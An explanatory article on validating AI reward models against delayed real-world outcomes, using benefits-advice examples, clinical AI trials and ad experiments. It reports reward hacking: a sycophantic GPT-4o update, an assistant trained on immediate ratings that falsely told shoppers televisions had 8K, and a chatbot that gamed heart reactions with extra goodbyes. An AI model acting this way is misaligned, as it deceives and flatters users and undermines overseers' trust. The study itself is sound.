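# Checking learned reward models against delayed real-world outcomes when some people's outcomes go unrecorded

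## Reward models, ratings and outcomes

A reward model is a model that developers train to score the outputs of another AI system. The score stands in for what people want from that system, and developers use it as a training target or to choose between versions. In mathematics and programming they can often do without a reward model, because a program can compare an answer with the known solution or run the code against tests. No program can check advice on a dispute with a landlord this way, so developers use a learned score instead. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) survey both program-checked and learned rewards in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, and note that learned scores "remain proxies for the intended objective".

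Because the score is a proxy, developers check it. They usually compare it with the judgment of a rater, a person or model that assesses a response without knowing what followed from it. They can instead compare it with outcomes, meaning what later happens to the people the system serves, such as whether a claimant still has a benefit after six months. Outcomes are closer to what such a system is for, but they take time to appear, have many causes, and are often recorded far better for some groups than for others. A faulty reward model could therefore do most of its harm to people whose outcomes are not recorded.

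### From comparisons to a score

Most reward models learn from pairs. A language model writes two responses to the same prompt, a rater picks the better one, and the reward model learns to predict the pick. The statistics go back to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who in 1952 proposed a model of paired comparisons in which every item has a hidden strength and the stronger item usually, but not always, wins. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, derives the modern form. If the reward model gives the two responses scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

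P(first preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Suppose a claimant asks an assistant that advises people on keeping a public benefit what to do about a review letter. One response is short and friendly, and tells the claimant to return the form by the date on the letter. The other is a page long and also explains how to prove that the form arrived, whom to tell about a change of address and how to appeal. The reward model scores the short response 1.4 and the long one 0.6. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers the short response is 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 69%.

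Training compares that prediction with the rater's choice. The loss on a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. Here it is 0.37 if the rater picked the short response and 1.17 if the rater picked the long one. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over all pairs, which pushes the scores of chosen responses up and those of rejected responses down.

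Only the difference between scores matters. Scores of 101.4 and 100.6 would give the same 69%, so a score of 1.4 means nothing by itself and is not the claimant's chance of keeping the benefit. Many factors also affect each score. In *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the book, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the rater's culture and the interface used to make the comparison.

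### From a score to a policy

A policy is one version of the AI system, seen as a rule that turns requests into responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start from a policy that can already follow instructions. They draw prompts from a dataset, let the policy write responses, score these with the reward model, and update the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The quantity they maximise is

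J(π) = average score of the responses that π writes − β × KL(π, π₀)

where π is the policy in training and π₀ the policy at the start. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's response probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a proxy, and a policy that drifts too far in pursuit of a high score may exploit its errors. A reward model can also improve a system without any further training. In best-of-N sampling the policy writes N responses and the user gets the one with the highest score.

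When a robot is trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, its actions change its surroundings, and later rewards reflect those changes. In RLHF, as Lambert explains, the response normally has no effect on the next prompt, and only the reward model scores it. The episode ends with that score, so the reward does not depend on whether the claimant sent the form back or lost the benefit anyway.

### Checking the score against ratings

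The standard check is ranking accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model gives its highest score to the response labeled as better. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) write in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that a main reason for its popularity is that it needs only preference labels and no access to the true goal.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a widely used test of this kind, has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. For most prompts the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The best reward model in the 2025 tests averaged 84.1% but scored 66.3% on precise instruction following. The labels come from various sources, but all concern the text of the response. For example,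 programs checked whether responses followed precise instructions, and two language models had to agree before a response counted as factually accurate.

Malik and colleagues also tested whether reward models with good benchmark scores lead to good policies. For best-of-N sampling, they largely do. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with performance when each reward model picked from 16 candidate responses. The link was weaker when the team trained policies on 17 reward models. Those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some high-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different base model than the policy, or had been trained on different prompts. The team concluded that accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient.

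Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, trained the same small policy with each of two reward models that had similar benchmark scores. The reward models scored 87.9% and 88.5% on a pairwise version of RewardBench 2, and were within a point of each other on two other benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on tests of science, code, instruction following and general ability while the other collapsed. The researchers attribute the difference to the rationales that both reward models write before choosing a response. The one that produced the collapsed policy was more likely to pick the right response on grounds such as formatting. This comparison covers only two reward models, but *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, also found that a higher score on the original RewardBench did not necessarily bring a better policy,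 and that a small reward model drove its policy towards longer answers.

Part of the explanation is that ranking accuracy counts all errors equally. Shang and colleagues prove, for a simplified policy with a single prompt, that a wrong score on a response the policy almost never produces has a negligible effect on training. Some errors even help, because a policy can get stuck on mediocre responses, and scoring those responses too low steers it away from them. The harm an error does therefore depends on the policy as well as the reward model.

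Most benchmarks, according to *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), evaluate reward models in isolation from the policies they produce. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) is an early exception. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, built it from 16,038 human preferences between chatbot answers, collected on the public voting site Chatbot Arena, and a second set of responses to problems with checkable solutions. They then tested whether scores on the benchmark predict what happens after training:

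1. They took nine well-regarded reward models and 8,000 prompts, and had one language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write 16 responses to each prompt.
2. Each reward model scored all the responses. Its top-scoring response became the "chosen" one, and a response from a randomly drawn rank became the "rejected" one.
3. The team trained a copy of the language model on each of the nine resulting datasets with direct preference optimization, a method that adjusts a policy straight from pairs.
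4. Over six days in September 2024, users of Chatbot Arena compared answers from the trained models and three unaltered ones, without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes.

Accuracy on the human preferences was the best single predictor of how the trained models fared with voters, and the team reports a correlation of 0.77 between its evaluations and the voting results. This estimate is rough because it rests on nine reward models, and the usual formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 0.95. Four of the nine trained models did no better with voters than the model they started from. A reward model's score in its weakest category also predicted the votes better than its average score did, which the team attributes to policies exploiting any weak spot in the reward model during training.

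The votes that Frick and colleagues call "downstream" performance do come after training, but they are still rater judgments. A user reads two answers and votes for the one they prefer before either has had any effect. PPE is useful for showing whether a reward model yields answers people like, but it doesn't measure whether those people were better off a month later. Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", and if the goal is an effect on someone's life, the vote that PPE predicts is another proxy.

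### When the score is wrong

A reward model is misspecified when it gives high scores to responses that do not serve the intended goal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) formally defines a reward as misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true objective's ranking of the responses. In the benefits example, if the long response more often keeps people on the benefit, a reward model that scores the short one higher ranks the pair incorrectly. Reward hacking may follow in training, when the policy shifts towards responses that raise the score and lower the true value.

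Pan and colleagues (2022), cited in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), distinguish three types of misspecification. A misweighted reward includes the right considerations in the wrong proportions. An ontological error replaces the intended measure with a different one, for instance by measuring a claimant's satisfaction instead of the claimant's security. A scope error measures the right thing over too narrow a range of time, places or people. Reward models trained on immediate ratings are almost inherently prone to scope errors, because a rater sees the response and nothing after it.

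In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that limited flattery. Offline evaluations had looked good, and a small number of users in a trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began to withdraw it three days after the rollout was complete. The trial relied on clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, much the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal, so it was unlikely to reveal a fault in that signal. Gehrmann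 (2025) argues more generally in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job and are prone to the same spurious correlations.

### What stands in the way of an outcome check

An outcome is a different kind of evidence from a rating, because whether the claimant keeps the benefit does not depend on what the rater thought of the advice. Ratings made in hindsight, after the rater has learned what happened, fall somewhere in between. Developers do not simply use outcomes instead of ratings because of three obstacles.

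The first obstacle is attribution. People lose benefits because rules change, because they fall ill, or because a letter goes to an old address, and a good adviser may attract the hardest cases. A raw loss rate does not separate the effect of the advice from these other factors. The second obstacle is delay. OpenAI says GPT-4o received five major updates in its first year in ChatGPT. At that pace, the policy that gave the advice is already two versions old when a six-month outcome arrives. The third obstacle is uneven capture. A group's capture rate is the share of its members whose outcomes enter the records, and it can differ widely between groups. Unlike delay, this problem can't be solved by waiting, because some outcomes will never be recorded.

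### The benefits adviser

All three obstacles can occur together in the example of the invented adviser. Harm here means wrongly losing the benefit within six months of the advice. The operator runs an experiment that randomly assigns each person to one of two arms. One arm gets the old policy, and the other gets a new policy trained on the reward model. Each arm has 8,000 people from group A and 2,000 from group B.

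| | Group A | Group B | Whole arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| People per arm | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| True harm, old policy | 800 (10%) | 200 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| True harm, new policy | 640 (8%) | 320 (16%) | 960 (9.6%) |
| Capture rate for six-month status | 90% | 30% | 78% |

The average under the new policy is 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 16% = 9.6%. Compared with the old policy, 160 fewer people in group A and 120 more in group B wrongly lose the benefit, so the total falls by 40 people in 10,000. The two responses to the review letter suggest how this might happen. A claimant with a settled address and a simple case needs only "Return the form by the date on the letter." If group B has more people who move often or whose forms get lost, the page of extra detail protected them, and raters who preferred the short answer taught the reward model to give that detail a lower score.

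An operator who wants only the fewest wrongful losses overall should narrowly prefer the new policy. One who also wants no group to end up worse off should not, because the harm rate in group B has risen by more than half. Both operators need the true rates to decide, but neither has them. For each arm, the records give the six-month status of about 7,200 people from group A and 600 from group B, so any plain average over the records underweights group B.

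## Choosing the outcome to check against

Outcomes cost more to collect than ratings and arrive later. The main reason to wait for them anyway is evidence that a system can please raters and still serve people badly.

### Where ratings and outcomes come apart

People usually rate advice before they act on it, so their rating depends on what they expect to happen, and the advice itself shapes that expectation. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that a policy trained on such ratings learns to raise people's expectations. They propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which a language model simulates what the user does next and what happens as a result. The evaluator sees the simulated result before judging the advice.

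Their main test was a simulated shop. The assistant could see the prices and features of three products. The customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but had to ask the assistant which products met it. The team measured how well each customer did with a score called true utility:

- 0 if the customer bought nothing
- −1 if the customer bought a product that did not meet the requirement
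- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid

A customer who paid $600 when a suitable television cost $480 would score 0.8. A larger language model played both the customers and the evaluators during training. When the team trained the assistant on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below zero. In one conversation, the assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none of the three did. The version trained with hindsight told the customer that none did.

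The team then recruited 200 people online for 10 shopping scenarios. In each scenario, 10 people used an assistant trained on immediate ratings and 10 used one trained with hindsight. Participants asked about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the assistant. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The team used those choices to calculate the regret rate.

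| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants received similar immediate ratings, but people who used the first one would, on average, have been better off buying nothing. Their immediate ratings also did not correlate significantly with their true utility. The purchases were hypothetical and both assistants were small models, so the size of the gap may differ in other systems.

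The experiment also missed some bad advice, because people who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating. If the assistant had wrongly told a customer that no product was suitable, the customer never found out, and the utility formula gave this missed purchase the same 0 as a sensible refusal. Similarly, if a benefits adviser talks an eligible person out of applying, that person never gets a decision that could show the advice was wrong.

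Evidence from real services is less dramatic. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Its GPT-4o-based tool, AI Consult, reads the clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with advice when it detects a problem. In early 2025 Penda gave a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic access to it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 40,000 visits with and without the tool. OpenAI funded the study and helped to run it.

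The researchers asked 108 physicians to rate the records of 5,666 visits, without telling them about the tool. In the main study period, the physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Penda phones patients eight days after a visit. Of those it reached, 3.8% in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). Penda had this information for only about 38.5% of visits, and the researchers treated the comparison as exploratory.

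A later trial largely avoided the problem of missing answers. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested an almost identical tool with 103 clinical officers and about 9,700 patients in 16 Penda clinics. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, kept calling those who did not answer, and lost touch with only 90. But the trial excluded patients who were unwilling or unable to take follow-up calls, which partly explains its high response rate.

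The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care and medical harm. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The difference was much clearer in expert ratings of 2,000 visits, where the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with the tool for each of diagnosis, treatment plan and clinical notes.

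The experts may have been right despite these results. In the first study, about 72 fewer visits per 1,000 had treatment errors. In the second, the best estimate was 5 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. If the tool prevented errors at a similar rate in both studies, most of those errors would not have led to a treatment failure within two weeks. Many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, and some errors may do harm only later. A large improvement in ratings can therefore come with a small change in outcomes, so an operator cannot work out the change in outcomes from the ratings alone.

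### What raters do better

Raters can judge a new policy before anyone depends on it. They can also compare two answers to the same request, such as the review letter, which keeps the person the same. An outcome check can't do this, because a claimant can act on only one piece of advice and no one observes what the other would have done for that claimant. It has to compare different people, and the differences between them add noise.

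Raters are also better placed to find rare harms, because they can identify unsafe advice without waiting for anyone to be hurt. Agweyu and colleagues recorded 33 hospital admissions and deaths, and an independent review linked none of them to the tool. According to simulations run after the first results, a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in such rare events. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that the tool had given with red alerts, and judged 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and another 11 definitely so.

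Reviewers can sometimes learn from a single case, even though a statistician can infer almost nothing from it. In the earlier study, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician who did not have access to AI Consult. The tool had been running silently and had logged several red alerts calling for a closer examination of the heart and lungs. The reviewers could see that the alerts might have prevented the death if the clinician had seen them.

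The expert testers' doubts about the flattering GPT-4o update proved a better guide than the trial users' approval, although OpenAI reports that the experts did not explicitly flag flattery and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company had no test for flattery in its release process. It has since promised to block releases on such doubts even when the results from users look good, which relies more on raters. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which relies more on later evidence.

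Expert ratings are also noisy. Korom and colleagues had two physicians rate about a quarter of the sampled visits. Despite training, shared examples and regular office hours for questions, the physicians' agreement on whether a visit contained an error was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Language models given the same form agreed with physicians slightly more often than physicians agreed with each other, but the models' ratings also showed a larger benefit. Treatment errors fell by 21.5% according to GPT-4.1's ratings, compared with 12.7% according to the physicians'. The researchers suggest that clinicians who work with a language model may learn to write notes that another language model rates highly.

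Raters are most useful for harms they can recognise in the text, such as a dangerous dose or a false claim about the law. They are less useful when the text looks fine but leaves out something only some readers need, as in the short answer to the review letter.

### From instant reactions to later status

A user may react to an answer immediately, then take some action, and later be better or worse off. Only the last of these is an outcome in the strict sense. The earlier signals are quicker to collect but easier to raise without helping anyone.

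Meta's chatbot lets users mark a response with a heart, called a Love reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, explain why Meta chose this signal to train on. They wanted a signal that was available in large numbers, had a clear meaning, and went with long-term satisfaction. To check the last point, they looked at whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day, allowing for how much they had used the chatbot on that day. For each rise of 10 percentage points in a signal's rate on the first day, the odds of staying changed as follows:

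| First-day signal | Odds ratio for staying |
|---|---|
| Love reaction | 1.08 |
| Thumbs up | 1.05 |
| Thumbs down | 0.93 |

Love had the strongest positive link, but users give it to only about 0.1% of messages. The team trained a reward model to predict the reaction, and its scores closely tracked Love rates in earlier live tests of other models. They then combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety to train two new policies. In a live test, the policy with a small weight on Love received 9.7% more Love reactions than the baseline, and the one with a larger weight received 28% more.

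Part of the gain came from more frequent goodbyes. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% under the baseline to 2.0% and 2.8% under the two new policies. Responses from both policies also contained about half as many follow-up questions, and the more heavily trained policy sometimes produced repeated goodbyes while the user was still typing. That policy's score from the helpfulness reward model fell by 16%. The Love reward model also tended to give lower scores to justified refusals and was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

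The link between hearts and retention is not very reassuring. People who enjoy a chatbot may both give hearts and come back, in which case producing more hearts would not make anyone stay. Even if hearts did cause people to stay, a 28% rise from a base of 0.1% is only 0.028 percentage points, which at the rate in the table would increase the odds of staying by only about 0.02%. Han and colleagues report no effect of the new policies on retention and warn that such long-term signals can be much harder to model.

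Behaviour takes more effort than tapping a heart icon, so it is usually better evidence, but its meaning depends on the setting. *Quality Over Clicks* (Sun, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an Alibaba shopping assistant that suggests questions for customers to tap. Clicks were too scarce at launch to train a reliable model, and a suggestion could attract clicks even if it was misleading or the assistant could not answer it. The team instead trained the system on a language model's ratings of whether each suggestion was answerable, accurate and informative. In a live test, this system led to 6.2% more buyers and 8.5% more orders than one trained without some of these steps. Orders closely reflect what the shop wants but are a weaker measure of what customers want, because every misled buyer in the experiment by Liang and colleagues would also have counted as an order.

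Patients' behaviour can even make worse care look better. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medication, as judged by physician raters, sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate medication. The researchers think that patients given medicine they did not need may still have felt that the clinic had met their needs. If Penda had treated every outside visit as a sign of poor care, needless prescribing would have looked like an improvement.

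Later status, such as whether a patient has recovered or a claimant still has a benefit, is closest to the goal and hardest to change through tone alone. It is also slow, subject to many other influences, and often missing. For the benefits adviser, the choices look like this:

| Signal | How close to the goal | How common | How slow | How the adviser could move it without helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
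| Thumbs-up on the answer | Far: the claimant has not acted yet | A small share of answers | Seconds | Be friendlier or sound more certain |
| Claimant comes back with another question | Unclear: may show trust or a failed first answer | Known for all who use the service under one account | Days or weeks | Leave out something the claimant needs |
| Form reaches the benefits office on time | Closer: a necessary step, but only one | Most claimants with a review, if the office shares its log | Weeks | Urge people to send incomplete forms |
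| Benefit status after six months | Closest | 90% of group A, 30% of group B | Six months | Difficult, unless the advice also affects whose status gets recorded |

An operator can collect several of these outcomes and use the early ones as warnings. A sudden drop in forms arriving on time is worth investigating at once. But if the forms arrive and people still lose the benefit, the operator should use the later outcome to decide whether the policy has failed.

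### When the record itself is biased

Even further along the chain, the available record may measure something slightly different from the goal. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), for example, studied a commercial score that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. Patients with the highest 3% of scores qualified automatically for a programme with dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The score was meant to reflect health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict the next year's medical costs.

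Judged against costs, the score worked well. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital, and at any given score the two groups went on to have roughly the same costs. At the median score, for instance, average costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues then repeated the comparison with health in place of cost. Formally, they asked whether

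E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

where R is the score, Y is the outcome, and E is the average outcome among patients with that score. With cost as Y, the two sides were nearly equal. With the number of active chronic illnesses as Y, they were not. At the score where patients qualified automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8.

The cause was unequal access to care. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, because they faced more obstacles to getting treatment and untreated illness costs an insurer less. By predicting costs accurately, the algorithm therefore underestimated Black patients' needs, even though it did not use race as an input. The researchers estimate that if equally sick patients had received equal scores, the Black share of those who qualified automatically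 would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The team trained three new algorithms on the same data to see how much depended on the choice of outcome. One predicted total costs, another avoidable costs from emergencies and hospital stays, and the third the number of active chronic illnesses. All three predicted each outcome reasonably well, but Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the total-cost algorithm and 26.7% under the illness algorithm. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the problem in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers to combine predictions of cost and health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

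This problem differs from a low capture rate. The insurer had cost records for everyone in the study, but cost was the wrong outcome to use, so the results were wrong. An accuracy check could not reveal this because it used the same outcome as the training. The researchers found the fault only because they also had diagnoses and laboratory results.

The same problem could arise with the invented benefits adviser. Suppose the operator finds six-month status hard to obtain and counts appeals instead, reasoning that people who wrongly lose a benefit will appeal. In group B, 200 people wrongly lose a benefit under the old policy and 320 under the new one. Suppose 20% of those harmed appeal under the old policy, whose long answer explains how to do so, but only 10% appeal under the new policy, whose short answer does not mention appeals.

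- Old policy: 20% of 200 = 40 appeals
- New policy: 10% of 320 = 32 appeals

Appeals fall by a fifth while wrongful losses rise by 60%, so the operator would see an apparent improvement even if every appeal were recorded. If 20% of wrongful losses had still led to appeals, there would have been 64 appeals, and the operator would have seen the rise. Appeals are a misleading measure here because the advice changes how often harm leads to one. Before choosing an outcome, an operator should ask whether the system can change what gets recorded without changing what happened, and whether the same harm is equally likely to be recorded in every group.

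### What to fix in writing before seeing data

With several outcomes, time limits and groups to choose from, someone can usually find a comparison that makes the new policy look good. Suppose the operator of the adviser examines four outcomes at three time points in two groups, for a total of 24 comparisons. If the new policy had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would be significant at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. Real comparisons overlap, so the chance would be lower, but still far above 5%. A written plan, dated before the first results arrive, removes most of the freedom to pick a favorable comparison.

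"Lost the benefit" is too broad an outcome because it includes people who found work and no longer qualify. The operator cares about wrongful loss, which someone has to judge case by case. Agweyu and colleagues faced a similar problem with treatment failure. They set the criteria in advance and had two physicians independently review each reported event without knowing whether the clinician had used the tool. A third physician decided when the two could not agree. An outcome check may therefore still need raters, but they judge what happened to a person rather than how an answer reads.

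**The horizon.** The plan should give the dates on which follow-up starts and ends. For the adviser, follow-up runs for six months from the day of the advice. A one-month limit would miss people whose reviews take longer. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 days may have been too short for some of their tool's effects to appear. If the operator intends to act on a surrogate, an early measurement used in place of the six-month outcome, the plan should name it too.

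The new policy would pass on the overall average, so the plan has to state that groups A and B each get their own result, and how the operator will decide who belongs to which. It should also record the expected capture rate for each group. Otherwise the operator may discover only at the end that the group most at risk has too few recorded outcomes to judge.

The **failure threshold** is the size of harm at which the operator will reject the policy. The plan must also say which direction counts as harm. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians with the tool classified fewer patients as being at risk of type 2 diabetes. The clinicians may have missed cases, or, as the researchers suggest, the tool may have recognised that some of these patients already had diabetes. It is much easier to favour the more reassuring explanation after seeing the result.

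A threshold also guards against reading "no significant difference" as "safe". Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, and they caution that it cannot establish that the tool is as safe as ordinary care, partly because they had set no limit in advance on how much extra harm would be acceptable. Suppose the adviser's operator sets such a limit, and will accept the new policy only if the 95% interval rules out a rise of more than 2 percentage points in group B's rate of wrongful loss. Each arm has about 600 recorded outcomes from that group. With a harm rate of 10% in both arms, the margin of error on the difference is

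1.96 × √(2 × 0.10 × 0.90 / 600) ≈ 3.4 percentage points

Even if the 600 people were typical of their group, a harmless new policy would pass only about one time in five. The operator can follow up more people in group B, enrol more of them, or accept a looser limit, but must decide before knowing which choice would favour the new policy.

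## Showing that the system caused the outcome

If the outcome is wrongful loss of the benefit within six months, the operator of the benefits adviser could check the logs to see whether claimants who received high-scoring responses kept the benefit more often. They probably did, but that wouldn't by itself show that the responses helped, because people with simple cases tend to get better answers and would have kept the benefit more often whatever the adviser wrote.

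### Why a correlation is not enough

Statisticians describe this problem with potential outcomes. For each claimant, let Y(high) be 1 if the claimant would wrongly lose the benefit after a high-scoring response and 0 otherwise. Define Y(low) the same way for a low-scoring response. The effect on that claimant of getting the high-scoring response instead of the low-scoring one is Y(high) − Y(low). Nobody can observe this difference, because each claimant acts on only one response.

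Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10,000 claimants use the old policy and that the response has no effect on any claimant's outcome. Half have simple cases, 4% of which end in wrongful loss, and half have hard cases, 16% of which do. The policy gives a high-scoring response to 80% of the simple cases but only 20% of the hard ones, because a simple case allows a short, confident answer.

| | Simple cases | Hard cases | All |
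|---|---|---|---|
| High-scoring response | 160 of 4,000 lose the benefit | 160 of 1,000 | 320 of 5,000 (6.4%) |
| Low-scoring response | 40 of 1,000 | 640 of 4,000 | 680 of 5,000 (13.6%) |

Claimants with high-scoring responses lose the benefit less than half as often, although the responses did nothing. The gap in any such comparison is a sum:

E[Y(high) | got high] − E[Y(low) | got low]
= E[Y(high) − Y(low) | got high] + (E[Y(low) | got high] − E[Y(low) | got low])

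The term before the plus sign is the effect of a high-scoring response on the people who received one. The term in brackets is the difference that would have existed anyway. In the table, the effect is zero and the pre-existing difference is 6.4 − 13.6 = −7.2 percentage points. Case difficulty is a confounder here, a factor that influences both the score and the outcome. Confounding can also hide a real benefit. If the policy wrote its best answers to the people in the most trouble, a good reward model would look harmful.

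The operator uses the reward model to choose between policies, so the claim to test is that moving to a policy with a higher average reward improves outcomes. If the new policy scores higher than the old one on the same prompts, then E[Y(new)] should be lower than E[Y(old)], where Y(new) and Y(old) are a claimant's outcomes under each policy and lower values are better. In the running example, this holds for claimants overall and for group A, but not for group B. Comparing two policies tests only one move, so the operator needs several comparisons before relying on the score to judge unused policies.

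### Four ways to compare policies

| Design | What the operator does | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise users | Assigns each claimant to one policy for the whole period | One claimant's policy does not affect another's outcome |
| Randomise responses | Picks a policy at random for every answer | The same, and the effect of an answer does not depend on the answers around it |
| Match within logs | Compares similar claimants who got different responses | The records contain every trait that influences both response and outcome |
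| Reweight logs | Counts an old response more if the new policy would be likelier to write it | The operator knows both policies' probabilities, and the old policy often wrote such responses |

Randomly assigning claimants to policies is the simplest method to defend. It gives the two arms the same mix of simple and hard cases, apart from chance differences, so the loss rate in each arm estimates what the rate would be if every claimant used that arm's policy. This holds even if the operator hasn't measured or considered case difficulty.

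Randomisation does not rule out interference, where the policy one person gets changes what happens to someone else. A claimant in the old arm may forward a helpful answer to a friend in the new one. If the new policy's short answers lead to more incomplete forms, the benefits office may fall behind and delay everyone's review. In both cases, the measured difference between the arms is smaller than it should be. The operator could randomise whole towns or offices instead, but would then have far fewer independent units to compare.

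Randomising the policy for each answer produces more data than randomising it for each user, and works well when the outcome follows directly from one answer. But keeping a benefit may depend on a dozen answers over several months. If a claimant asks ten questions and each answer has a one-half chance of coming from the new policy, the chance that all ten do is 1 in 1,024, or about ten of every 10,000 such claimants. Earlier answers can also hide the effect of later ones. A claimant who learned how to appeal from a long answer in March loses nothing when a short answer in April leaves it out, so the short answer looks harmless. Randomising by user avoids both problems because it measures the effect of the whole series of answers, although it can't show which answer made the difference.

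The policy may also change during the experiment. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities, suggests treating the outcome as a function of a sequence of treatments, Y(Z₁, Z₂, …, Zₜ). If the operator updates the new policy in month three, the experiment compares two sequences of treatments and no longer estimates the effect of the new policy's initial version.

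The analysis has to match the unit of randomisation. In their live test of policies trained on Love reactions, Han and colleagues randomised users but calculated the margin of error as if each of the million prompts in an arm were independent. Some users give Love reactions far more readily than others, so the true margin is probably wider. The 9.7% rise for the policy with a small weight on Love had a p-value of 0.034, and a standard error only 9% larger would have raised it above 0.05. The 28% rise would remain significant at the 0.05 level even if the standard error more than doubled.

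### Matching in the logs: the Pandora experiment

Pandora, an American internet radio service, had the data to compare random assignment with the alternatives. From June 2014 to April 2016 it randomly assigned each listener to one of nine levels of advertising and kept them at that level throughout. About 35 million people took part, including 18 million in a control group with the usual number of ads. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) first estimated the effect of one extra ad per hour from the random assignment. They then tried to estimate the same effect from the control group alone, where the number of ads varied for ordinary commercial reasons.

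| Method | Change in hours listened per extra ad per hour |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | −2.1% |
| Simple regression | −3.5% |
| Regression adjusting for age, postcode and earlier listening | −6.3% |
| Using only differences in average ad load between age groups and local markets | −11.5% |

Adjustment made the estimate worse. Without the experiment, an analyst would have seen the more careful methods agree that the effect was large, and might well have concluded that the simple regression understated it. The amount of data did not help either, because the simple regression was wrong despite a 95% margin of error of less than 0.1 percentage points, narrower than the experiment's 0.23. Following the same listeners over 20 months gave an estimate of −6.6%, while the randomised estimate for comparable listeners was −2.3%.

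Goli and colleagues suspect that part of the bias came from limits on how often one person hears the same ad. People who listen for many hours use up the ads available to them, so heavy listening causes a low ad load as well as the other way round.

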